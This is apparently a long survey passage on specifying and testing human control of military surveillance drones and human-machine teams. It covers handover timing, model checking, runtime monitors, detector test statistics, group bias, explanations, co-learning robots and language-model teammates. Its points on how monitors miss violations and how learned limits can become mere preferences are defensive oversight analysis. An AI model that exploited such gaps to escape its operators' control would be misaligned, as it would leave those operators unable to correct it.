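An agreement affects a drone only once something in the drone's software corresponds to it. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this link a semantic anchor. In their simplest example, a program makes a robot repeatedly turn left, turn right and move straight on. To let people forbid left turns, a developer adds a variable that the program checks before each left turn, and the anchor sets that variable to "false" when the prohibition applies.

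In their other, more worrying example, the robot has no such variable and chooses where to go from a map that scores how desirable each place is. The anchor gives the places on its left a low score. This makes the prohibition only a preference, so the robot will still go left if everything to the right scores even lower. An officer who reads "left turns prohibited" on the screen would have no reason to suspect this. A specification should therefore include a test of each anchor in situations where the robot has a strong incentive to break the rule. For neural networks, van Diggelen and colleagues leave open how to make the link.

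### A diagram that runs

An alternative is to use a diagram that is already tied to the code, as Evertsz and Thangarajah (2020) do with the TDF-T notation in *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems*. They developed the approach for air combat training, where the support staff who play the wingmen and the enemy typically far outnumber the trainees. The aim is to let mixed teams of people and software agents play these roles.

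A TDF-T model has diagrams that show how the team's goal divides into smaller goals, which role is responsible for each goal, and who fills each role. Another diagram, the coordination plan, shows the order and timing of the steps and which ones happen at the same time. While the agents run the plan, the person sees the same diagram with the actual names and positions filled in.

They tested this with the strategy game StarCraft. The player was one of four marines protecting a messenger and was responsible for the western side. When enemies attacked from the east, the plan sent the northern marine to help there and told the player to fill the gap in the north-west. Sixteen people with a computer science background took part, eight with the diagrams and eight without. Seven of the eight with diagrams moved to the north-west. None of those without diagrams did, and six of them ran east, leaving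 their own side open.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that diagrams are the reason. The comparison group got written instructions beforehand but no message during the game about filling the gap. A line of text saying "Move north-west" might have worked just as well. A fairer test would give both groups the same information at the same moment.

The players who ran east remembered their orders but thought the surprise attack had made them obsolete. Evertsz and Thangarajah believe the diagram prevented this misunderstanding by appearing after the attack, which suggested that the plan was still current. A drone's alert could similarly show that the drone has already changed its route because of the people, so that the operator doesn't waste time correcting the old route.

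TDF-T is the better notation for building the system because its diagrams specify the machine's behaviour more closely. With it, the designer of the drone's handover would have had to choose a trigger and an order of events. But it has no equivalent of the TNO symbols for how much attention a task takes or whether the task is a moral one. It also can't guarantee what the person will do, since, as Evertsz and Thangarajah note, people are free to act independently of the team. A project could sensibly use a TNO pattern to decide who should make which decision, and something like TDF-T to specify the sequence.

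### Does the operator have time?

Whether the operator *can* do her duty in 19 seconds is a question about people, and even a rough calculation helps. The figures here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second and detects people 300 metres ahead. It will be above them in 300 / 15 = 20 seconds. The takeover has five steps:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The alert reaches the operator's screen. | 1 second |
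| She notices it. | 4 seconds |
| She works out what is going on. | 8 seconds |
| She decides what to do. | 4 seconds |
| Her command reaches the drone and takes effect. | 1 second |
| Total | 18 seconds |

The takeover succeeds with two seconds to spare. At 20 metres per second, the operator has only 15 seconds and the takeover fails, even though the drone, the operator and the drawing are the same.

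Eighteen seconds is only an average, however. Suppose her takeover time *T* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 18 seconds and a standard deviation of 3. The chance that she misses the limit is P(*T* > 20) = 1 − Φ((20 − 18)/3), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is about 25%. A handover that works on paper would therefore fail about one time in four. Speed makes a large difference:

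| Speed | Time available | Handovers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 15 seconds | 84% |
| 15 m/s | 20 seconds | 25% |
| 12 m/s | 25 seconds | 1% |

The last figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 second for noticing, and 2 seconds each for working out the situation and for deciding. If the times for the three steps vary independently, their variances add up to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, which gives the standard deviation of 3 seconds assumed above. But a tired operator is likely to be slow at all three. If the times are perfectly correlated, the standard deviations add up to 5 seconds, and the share of missed handovers at 12 metres per second rises from 1% to 8%. If she has left her desk on one flight in twenty, slowing down can't bring the share of missed handovers below 5%.

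Research on human performance suggests other adjustments. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes the Hick-Hyman law, according to which people take longer to decide when they have more choices. Choosing among six responses on a screen instead of two will therefore use up some of the spare time. The survey also describes a short period after one signal in which a person can't respond to another.

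The delay is much longer when two drones send alerts at the same moment. If the operator handles them one after the other, she finishes with the first after 18 seconds and then needs another 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 seconds for the second. The total is 31 seconds, so the drones would have to fly slower than 10 metres per second. A pattern drawn for one operator and one drone doesn't show this added delay.

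A drone that can hover could stop short of the people and wait, which removes the deadline. A fixed-wing aircraft, which can't hover, could turn away instead. The designer can use the calculation to tell when such a default is essential.

### What can a proof establish?

Once the rules have deadlines, software can check them against a model of the team. The main requirement for the drone might be:

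□(*d* → ◇≤20 (*c* ∨ *t*))

The formula means that whenever the drone detects a person (*d*), within 20 seconds either the operator takes control (*c*) or the drone turns away (*t*). It is written in temporal logic, which, unlike deontic logic, can express time limits.

A model checker is a program that searches every state a model can reach for one that breaks the rule. Suppose the operator can be in four states, the drone in five and the radio link in two, and a timer counts from 0 to 20. That gives at most 4 × 5 × 2 × 21 = 840 combinations. A computer can search them almost instantly, while a group of officers looking at the drawing would try perhaps a dozen.

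If the rule can fail, the checker returns the sequence of events that leads to the failure. For example, the operator might take control after 19 seconds, just as the link drops. The drone turns away at 20 seconds as instructed, while her screen still shows that she is flying it. This meets the main requirement but violates a second one, that the screen always show who is in control. Wang and Pinto treat such mode confusion as one way the human part of a system fails. They point out that safety analyses have traditionally included the operator only as a safeguard against the machine's faults, not as a possible source of failure.

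*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), a study of air transport within cities, extends the method. The researchers develop scenarios to identify what the people and the machine do, and derive requirements from these scenarios. They then build a formal model of the whole system, assign some requirements to the human and others to the machine, and prove that the team is safe if both meet their requirements. Finally, they run the scenarios in a simulation and translate the machine's behaviour into input for the model checker nuXmv to verify that the machine meets its requirements.

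This is a good division of labour, but the proof relies on the operator meeting her requirement, and nuXmv cannot verify that a real person will. For the drone, the requirement would be to respond within 19 seconds of the alert. On the illustrative figures, she would miss that deadline a quarter of the time, even if the proof were flawless.

The main requirement has another weakness, because a drone that always turns away is safe and satisfies it even when nobody is at the desk to control the drone. The specification therefore also needs a rule that the drone carries out any order it receives before the deadline. Proving both rules still would not show that the operator looked at the images before giving orders.

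Larger teams are harder to model. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes how researchers have model-checked teams of robots. It says that different kinds of robot may each need a different formal method, which would make it difficult to link proofs about single robots to a proof about the team. It also notes that earlier work on robots and people assumed they were close together and that the robot could watch the person continually. Those assumptions don't hold for a drone several kilometres from its operator, which can't see whether the operator is looking at the screen.

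### Monitors and trials

A proof covers the model, while a runtime monitor checks what happens in the real mission. The monitor compares events, as they occur, with the agreements, records violations, and can trigger a fallback such as turning away. Computer scientists have worked on this for teams of software agents. *Specifying and Monitoring Obligations* (2011), for example, uses a framework with explicit obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The drone's monitor could easily establish that an alert went out within a second, or that the operator pressed a button after 23 seconds.

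But a monitor needs accurate information. In TRADR's evaluation in November 2017, the software was supposed to detect when tasks started and stopped, but the triggers never fired, and people had to update the task list by hand. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues later compared the list with what the team had said over the radio on two of its outings. People had entered only 23% of the tasks and updates on one outing and 56% on the other. The researchers estimate that working triggers would have got 73% and 88% right. That would be an improvement, but the firefighters warned that a list with mistakes could cause dangerous confusion.

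Monitoring a prohibition is even harder. If the drone's software doesn't recognise the man under the tree, a monitor that uses the same software won't detect that the drone flew over him. Only an independent source, such as a second sensor or an observer on the ground during a test, can reveal the violation.

Trials with people provide the distribution of takeover times and some idea of what operators understood, which proofs and monitors do not. They should include dull flights as well as busy ones, since Wang and Pinto cite evidence that performance also suffers when people have too little to do. An operator who has watched empty fields for three hours may well be slower than one who sat down five minutes ago. Trials also need to be large, because small ones can easily miss rare failures.

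Simulation with a computer model of the operator can reduce the number of live trials. A simulation can run thousands of handovers overnight, but it tests only the scenarios it is given, whereas a proof covers everything in the model. Wang and Pinto consider the human model harder to build than the models of the machine and its surroundings. An army would learn little about a soldier under fire from a simulated operator whose reaction times come from an office experiment.

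### Measuring what the operator understood

Many of the patterns' requirements for people concern their state of mind. Wang and Pinto call workload, trust and situation awareness "hidden states", which researchers understand in a general way but can't easily define precisely or measure directly. Workload has no generally accepted formal definition, and different measures of it often disagree. TRADR timed its robots' notifications by the firefighters' mental load, which a human observer estimated and typed in during the mission.

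van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures of meaningful human control for laboratory tests. Two of them, experienced control and values evaluation, are familiar from the triage study, as the feeling of control and the match with the person's own values. Questionnaires and interviews can capture the first. Since nobody can observe a person's values directly, they suggest asking team members afterwards whether they found the decisions ethically appropriate. The third measure, moral ability, is whether the decision maker had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to make the right decision and understand its moral complications.

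Moral ability is the most useful of these for a specification, because a tester can break it into parts. Time is easy to measure. The tester can check situation awareness by freezing the screen, as in the firefighters' survey, and asking how many people are below and whether any are children. Prior control needs a different test, since the officer must predict the moral context accurately. Before each flight, she could write down how likely the drone is to encounter a funeral, a market or a group of children. After thirty flights, the tester could compare her estimates with what the drones encountered. If she gave funerals a 1% chance and they turned up on six flights, she doesn't know the village well enough.

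Values evaluation is more likely to mislead. People judge a decision more kindly when it turned out well, so an operator who let the drone fly low over a courtyard may call this appropriate because nobody complained. She might also sincerely approve of something unlawful. The earlier set of measures by van der Waa and colleagues included a separate check on whether the team's behaviour followed ethical guidelines, but the 2023 set replaced it with moral ability. A specification should include both, since an outsider can check behaviour against written guidelines.

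The measures can also conflict. Suppose the operator is making coffee when the alert arrives, and the drone turns away by itself. The family in the courtyard keeps its privacy, and she approves when she hears about it, so the values evaluation score is good, but her moral ability at that moment was zero. Van Diggelen and colleagues don't set a minimum score for any of the measures or a rule for combining them. For weapons, a low score on moral ability should probably count as a failure regardless of the other two scores.

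### What testers and lawyers ask for

Military rules set similar requirements in looser terms. Van Diggelen and colleagues quote the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which requires designs to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic operational tests. British policy refers to understanding the "appropriate form of human involvement" for each application or context.

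The American phrase refers to judgement, which isn't quite the same as control. A commander who studies an area carefully and then launches a weapon she can't recall has exercised judgement, but whether she also had control depends on how well she foresaw what the weapon would encounter. A test programme could therefore satisfy the directive without measuring any of the takeover times above.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The legal reviewer has to consider, for instance, whether the weapon's users can distinguish civilians from combatants. If an armed drone leaves this to its operator, the answer depends on her as much as on the drone. A pattern with its agreements and test results would show the reviewer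 precisely what the operator is supposed to do and how often she manages it.

It would also show when to repeat the review. On the illustrative figures, a software update that raised the drone's speed from 15 to 20 metres per second would raise the share of missed handovers from 25% to 84%. A lawyer may still conclude that nothing important has changed, because the airframe, camera and warhead are the same.

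None of these rules sets a number for "appropriate", and a contract needs one. A navy might require that in 99 of 100 handovers the operator decides in time and can then correctly describe who was below the drone. Raising the requirement to 99.9 would mean slower drones or more operators, while lowering it would mean more decisions that nobody really made. By TNO's definition, choosing the number is a moral decision, because it affects people's privacy and sometimes their lives. The commander or the ministry should make that choice openly rather than leave it to the engineer who writes the requirements.

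## Do the patterns still hold when the machine's behaviour is learned?

A contract that requires 99 good handovers in 100 also has to count the times when the drone should have called the operator and didn't. The operator misses no deadline in these cases, because the time limit starts only when an alert arrives. The alerts depend on software that recognises people in camera images. The software learned to do this from examples, so its developers can't check its rules one by one as they could check a flight plan.

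### Three types of AI

In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues use a NATO classification of AI into three types. The first type, which includes guided torpedoes and military planning software, follows instructions and search procedures that people have programmed. These systems are typically deterministic, so the same situation always leads to the same action. The second type, which includes programs that recognise objects in a camera stream, learns from historical data and then handles new cases. The third type uses a model of its social surroundings to adapt to people and cope with an open world. The chapter's examples are self-driving supply vehicles and highly autonomous unmanned aircraft.

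Each type is less predictable than the last. An engineer can work out what a torpedo will do from its instructions. With a learned detector, she can only look at how it handled earlier images and judge whether the next one will be similar. With the third type, what the machine does also depends on the people around it. The drone might call one operator about a distant figure and not call another, because it has learned that the second operator dislikes interruptions.

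The ranking is only a rough guide, though. A trained network that has stopped learning is usually as deterministic as a torpedo and gives the same output for the same image. People can't predict it because they rarely see the same image twice and don't know which small differences matter. Planning software can also surprise the staff with its plan while following every programmed instruction. One drone may contain all three types, for example a programmed autopilot, a trained detector, and a module that adjusts alerts to the operator's workload.

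### What the patterns take for granted

Patterns in which the machine calls a person depend on the machine to flag the right moments. Pattern 10 of the 2023 set and the coactive pattern of 2020 are examples. In pattern 5, the operator is supposed to notice the civilians herself, but if the drone's software selects the images she sees, she also depends on it to show her the right ones.

Patterns of prior control assume that the machine stays within its limits. This is a small assumption when the limit is only on height, but a ban on flying low over civilians also depends on the machine's detector recognising civilians.

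Finally, goal-based control and human-machine teaming assume that the machine will keep behaving as it did when people learned to predict it. People develop system understanding and justified trust largely by watching the machine work. An overnight software update can make what they have learned out of date, even though the drawing of the team pattern stays the same.

The soldiers in TNO's virtual-reality trial expected robots to improve over time, and trust in them to grow slowly as they did. They said trust "comes on foot but goes on horseback". But as a robot improves, its behaviour changes, so the soldiers would have to keep relearning what to expect from it.

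The 2023 chapter also makes a recommendation that is hard to reconcile with these assumptions. Van Diggelen and colleagues think supervisory control works best with deterministic systems and is not enough for more advanced AI. They recommend that designers build such AI as a teammate that actively manages its collaboration with people. This teammate would choose when to involve a person, so people would rely more on the machine's judgement when its behaviour is harder to predict.

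### How many tests does a detector need?

Suppose testers fly the surveillance drone towards people *n* times, in varied conditions, and it alerts the operator every time. The miss rate *p* is the chance that the detector fails to report a person who is there. If the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the testers need so many tests that a detector with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

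0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 tests. The number grows quickly as the standard gets stricter:

| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the second figure from 299 to 473. Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on how often the drones meet people. At that rate, a unit with 1,000 encounters a year would have about ten in which nobody got a call. Those misses alone would use up everything the contract allows, even if the operator were never late. If she also missed 1% of deadlines, about 2% of handovers would fail.

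A detector can meet the requirement and still fail the test. One that misses one person in 200, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a miss. A supplier who fails will retrain the detector and try again. But if ten versions each have a miss rate of 1%, and each goes through a new set of 299 tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A buyer should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

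The tests must also be independent. Three hundred video frames of the same farmer amount to little more than one test. Filming ten people from thirty angles each is closer to running ten tests than 300. Ten tests without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 26%.

The contract needs to limit false calls as well as misses, because a drone could achieve a low miss rate by calling all the time. Suppose the detector checks the ground once a second and wrongly reports a person in 1% of the checks over empty land. That makes 36 false calls an hour. If each takes the operator 18 seconds, as in the earlier takeover example, she spends almost 11 minutes of every hour on them and will probably start to ignore the alerts.

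### New places and new versions

These tests cover only one version of the detector and the kinds of terrain where the testers flew it. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of people in open fields and 10% of people among trees, and the testers flew it only over fields. If the unit then moves to a region where one in five encounters happens among trees, the overall miss rate becomes 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%. That is nearly five times the rate in open fields, although the drone has not changed.

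The developers could retrain the detector with pictures of people among trees. This would probably improve detection there, but it could also change how the detector performs over fields, because the same network handles both. The old test results would then apply to a detector that the unit no longer uses. If the detector were updated monthly, retesting it each time to a standard of 0.1% would take 2,995 × 12 = 35,940 tests a year.

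Recorded images are an affordable way to test a detector, but only if it hasn't learned from them. Once developers have used the failures from a test to improve the detector, a perfect score on the same images shows very little. The buyer should keep some test images that the supplier never sees.

Testing is hardest when the machine keeps learning in use. Van Zoelen and colleagues imagine such software in the wildlife-monitoring case from their workshop. It learns from the labels an expert gives to sounds and images, and also from what she chooses to browse. A drone operator who dismisses alerts because she is busy could teach similar software not to alert her to people under trees, without knowing that she was changing its behaviour.

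A unit can avoid this by storing the operator's corrections and retraining the detector only between missions. The pattern should then include a retraining phase that ends when a named person accepts the new version. The operator may need to learn how the new version behaves.

### Whom does the detector miss?

An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. Suppose 95% of the people the drone meets are adults and 5% are children. If the detector misses 0.5% of the adults and 10.5% of the children, the drone fails to report more than one child in ten even though the overall miss rate is 1%.

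Van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues (2021), in *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, designed patterns for a similar problem in diabetes care. A program that learns from patient data may give worse predictions for an ethnic group that appears too rarely in the data. Correcting such a bias usually lowers the program's average accuracy, so somebody must weigh fairness against accuracy. They treat this as a moral decision and describe several ways to divide it:

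- Human Moral Decision-Maker: the program only makes predictions. An AI developer checks whether they are accurate for every group, and stops the program to change the model if they aren't.
- Coactive Moral Decision-Maker: the program checks its own accuracy for each group and calls a person when it crosses a boundary that people have set. They then change the model together.
- Suggesting Machine: this works out the last step of the coactive pattern. If diagnoses are, say, over 10% less accurate for one group, the program simulates the available corrections and recommends one, and the person chooses.

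The listed disadvantages are that the person may overlook a moral choice because she has too much or too little to do, the program may fail to recognise a sensitive case, and people may trust its suggestion too readily.

Unlike the military patterns, these show somebody changing the model, but in the first pattern that person is a developer. In the drone example, an engineer at the supplier might decide how many extra false calls to accept in order to miss fewer children. By TNO's definition this is a moral decision, and the commander might never hear of it. Van Stijn and colleagues suggest extending the pattern language so that a team can communicate with outside parties, such as the developers or an auditing committee. That would let the commander learn of the engineer's choice.

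The program's check on itself is harder to transfer to a drone, because a drone that misses a child gets no correction, whereas a doctor's later diagnosis can reveal that a prediction was wrong. Testers can measure the miss rate for children only in trials where they know where everyone is. Each group needs its own 299 tests, so ten groups would need 2,990. Combinations such as children lying down in snow also need to be considered, and van Stijn and colleagues leave biases against unforeseen combinations of characteristics for future work.

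Of the 30 researchers and developers approached at TNO, 20 rated the patterns in a questionnaire. Most found the patterns understandable and reusable, but the most common rating for effectiveness was neutral. Participants said they couldn't easily judge effectiveness so early in the design. The high ratings for understanding are weaker evidence than they look, because the participants work for the organisation where much of the method began and they rated their own understanding. Nobody checked whether different participants interpreted a pattern in the same way.

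### Training data and explanations

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the selection of training examples as a form of prior control. The selection certainly has an effect, and a developer who adds thousands of pictures of people under trees will probably reduce the misses there. But people can't read a large set of pictures and discuss what it means, as they can with an order. If the volunteers at the test site all wore bright jackets, the network may have learned to look for jackets. In that case, whoever picked the pictures influenced the drone without making an informed choice about the result, and the NATO working definition requires both. The selection may also happen years before the mission, at a company whose staff have never heard of the village.

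Van Diggelen and colleagues want explainable AI for goal-based control, so that operators can learn how a system turns goals into actions. One common kind of explanation is badly suited to this, as van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021) show in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*. In the arrangement they describe, a trained model labels an image, and a separate reasoning program then uses background knowledge to justify the label. They stress that this justification is unrelated to the model's inner workings.

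Suppose a detector labels a lorry as military because the photograph is dark. The reasoning program justifies the label on the grounds that the lorry has a canvas cover and is parked near a barracks. The operator checks both facts, finds them correct and accepts the label with more confidence, although she has learned nothing about the detector.

An explanation can also cover the whole model. Van Bekkum and colleagues cite work in which a second network learns general logical rules from how a classifier handles its inputs. An officer could study these rules before a mission, when she has time. She might learn, for instance, that the detector counts only upright shapes as people. She could not learn this from an explanation of a single alert, because a drone that misses a man lying down sends no alert. The rules would still only approximate the model's behaviour, and new ones would be needed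 after every retraining.

### Limits outside the trained part

Designers can avoid some of these problems by enforcing the limits outside the network. A small programmed unit between the network and the motors could block any command that would take the drone below 60 metres or outside the search area. The unit measures height and position without the detector, so it works even when the detector performs badly, and it still works after retraining. Engineers can verify it with the methods they use for ordinary software. The Harpy's two-hour limit has the same advantage, because it relies on a clock rather than on recognising objects.

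Such limits are crude, though. The unit can't enforce "don't fly low over people" because it has no data on where the people are. "Don't go below 60 metres in or near the village" protects the villagers but also prevents a close look at the bridge. The operator could have a key that lifts the limit for one approach while she watches the video. This would combine prior control of the ordinary flight with real-time control of the exception.

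The team has to know where the trained part of the machine ends before anyone can place a limit outside it. A team design pattern doesn't show this boundary, because it represents the whole machine as one figure with one head. The notation of van Bekkum and colleagues shows it by using rectangles for data and symbols, ovals for processes and hexagons for models. It also labels each model as statistical, like a neural network, or semantic, like a set of written rules.

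In this notation, the drone's alert would have three steps. A training process turns example images into a statistical model. The model turns a camera image into the symbol "person". A written rule then turns "person on the path" into an alert. An engineer can prove that the rule does what it should, but she has to test the model.

The same division helps engineers locate faults. Van Bekkum and colleagues discuss programs that add handwritten digits. Developers could train a network to do the whole task, but many researchers have found it more efficient to turn each digit into a symbol first and then add the symbols with ordinary arithmetic. A wrong sum must then come from a misread digit. Similarly, if the drone's rule is correct and no alert comes, the engineers would know to check the detector.

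Van Bekkum and colleagues also define a triangle for actors such as people and robots, but say that their patterns don't use it explicitly yet. A project could use both their notation and TNO's, since theirs doesn't show the operator and TNO's doesn't show what happens inside the machine. Van Stijn and colleagues started to do this by consulting an earlier set of such diagrams, *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019), to work out what their patterns require of the AI. But one of the resulting requirements is just "Machine Learning", which is too general to test.

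### A robot that learns from its partner

So far, change in the machine has looked like a fault to contain. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) starts from the observation that human colleagues also change, and that they become predictable to each other through exploration and mutual learning. Between people and machines, the paper calls this process co-learning. The partners alternate between adapting to each other, often without noticing, and discussing what has changed, so that useful habits last and carry over to new situations.

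Their experiment covered the first stage. Twenty-four people each worked with a simulated robot to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift and break large rocks. The person could lift only small ones but could foresee how the pile would fall. Each pair did five runs of one level and then three of a harder one. The robot learned by trial and error and got a lower score for taking longer or for letting rocks fall on the victim.

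The robot had little to learn, since it only had to pick one of three prewritten routines for each of four phases of the task. That gives 3^4 = 81 possible strategies. The robot spent most of the first three runs trying out one routine after another, and even by the eighth run it was unclear whether its behaviour had stabilised. The researchers had expected it to settle on one sequence for most participants, but they rejected this claim. Only one of their five claims held completely, which was that different people would develop different ways of doing the task.

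People's ratings of how smoothly they worked with the robot started high, fell when it switched routines in the second and third runs, and recovered by the fifth. They dropped again when the harder level made old strategies useless. A soldier whose robot gets an update might well experience the same dip during a mission.

The robot's learning also seemed to depend on the person. In the final grouping, eight participants never adapted to the robot, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting, and seven actively steered it, for instance by waiting on top of a rock they wanted it to lift or break. The robots in the last group learned to use the less obvious routines earlier. Van Zoelen and colleagues didn't test this difference statistically, so it is only suggestive. If it holds, identical robots trained alongside different soldiers may behave differently, so one soldier couldn't simply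 borrow another's.

From the recordings, the researchers extracted 23 interaction patterns, five of them stable ways of working and 18 sudden adaptations. In one of the stable patterns, "damage control", the person concentrates on preventing the robot from doing harm. On a drawing of joint work, this would look like good cooperation. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2021), a related study with a physical robot, notes that many adaptations are subtle, unconscious and difficult to observe. A team could therefore drift into damage control without anyone updating its design pattern.

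Learning by trial and error also requires the robot to make mistakes. In the first level, breaking rocks could easily injure the victim, but the algorithm still made the robot try it. This is acceptable in a simulation but not near a real victim. Having people write the routines does not prevent such mistakes, because a routine that is harmless in one phase can be dangerous in another.

For future work, van Zoelen and colleagues recommend having the robot store successful sequences of interaction as rules, instead of waiting for it to settle on one best strategy. This seems to be the paper's most promising idea for military use, because a stored sequence has a beginning and an end, so people can name, test and forbid it. A good sequence could even be added to the library.

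People would have to recognise such sequences first. For the dataset *Identification and formalization of human-machine collaboration patterns* (2025), participants watched videos of people and software agents working together, picked out patterns and recorded them using an ontology. In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (2022), Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues evaluated patterns for learning together in a search-and-rescue task, using a "Wizard of Oz" set-up in which a person plays the AI. Such a test can show how people respond to the patterns, but not whether a real algorithm could follow them. In an army, this second stage would naturally take place during the debriefing, which the soldiers in TNO's trial expected to be very important.

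### Teammates built on language models

A language model makes every assumption behind the patterns harder to satisfy. Like a detector, it learns from data, but it also responds to the person it is talking to, so it belongs partly to the second type of AI and partly to the third.

The machine may not flag the right moments under pressure. The leading models that Wu and colleagues studied took the initiative less often on a busy day than on a quiet one, so testers who tried only quiet days would overestimate them. The machine's behaviour may also change if the supplier replaces the model or the officer phrases her order differently. For example, "keep clear of people" and "avoid civilians" might produce different routes. The calculation with 299 tests works only if the tests resemble the orders that officers will give, and nobody has a complete list of those orders.

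Limits are a problem too, because a limit written into the model's instructions is more text for the trained part to interpret. A drone with a language model on board would therefore still need the programmed unit that blocks low flight.

Language models could also fix a weakness of the older systems. TRADR's software had trouble with firefighters' short spoken replies, and IMMENS doesn't register orders that officers give each other by voice. A language model could turn a spoken order such as "hold fire until I'm back" into a work agreement with a debtor, a condition and an end, and show it on the screen. The officer would confirm or correct it, and a programmed component would then enforce it. The model could still get the words wrong, but the officer would have a chance to notice before the order took effect.

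This works for orders with a condition that a program can check, such as a height, a time or the officer's return. An order like "call me if anything looks wrong" has no such condition. Only the trained part can judge what looks wrong, so the officer has to rely on how it behaved in tests.
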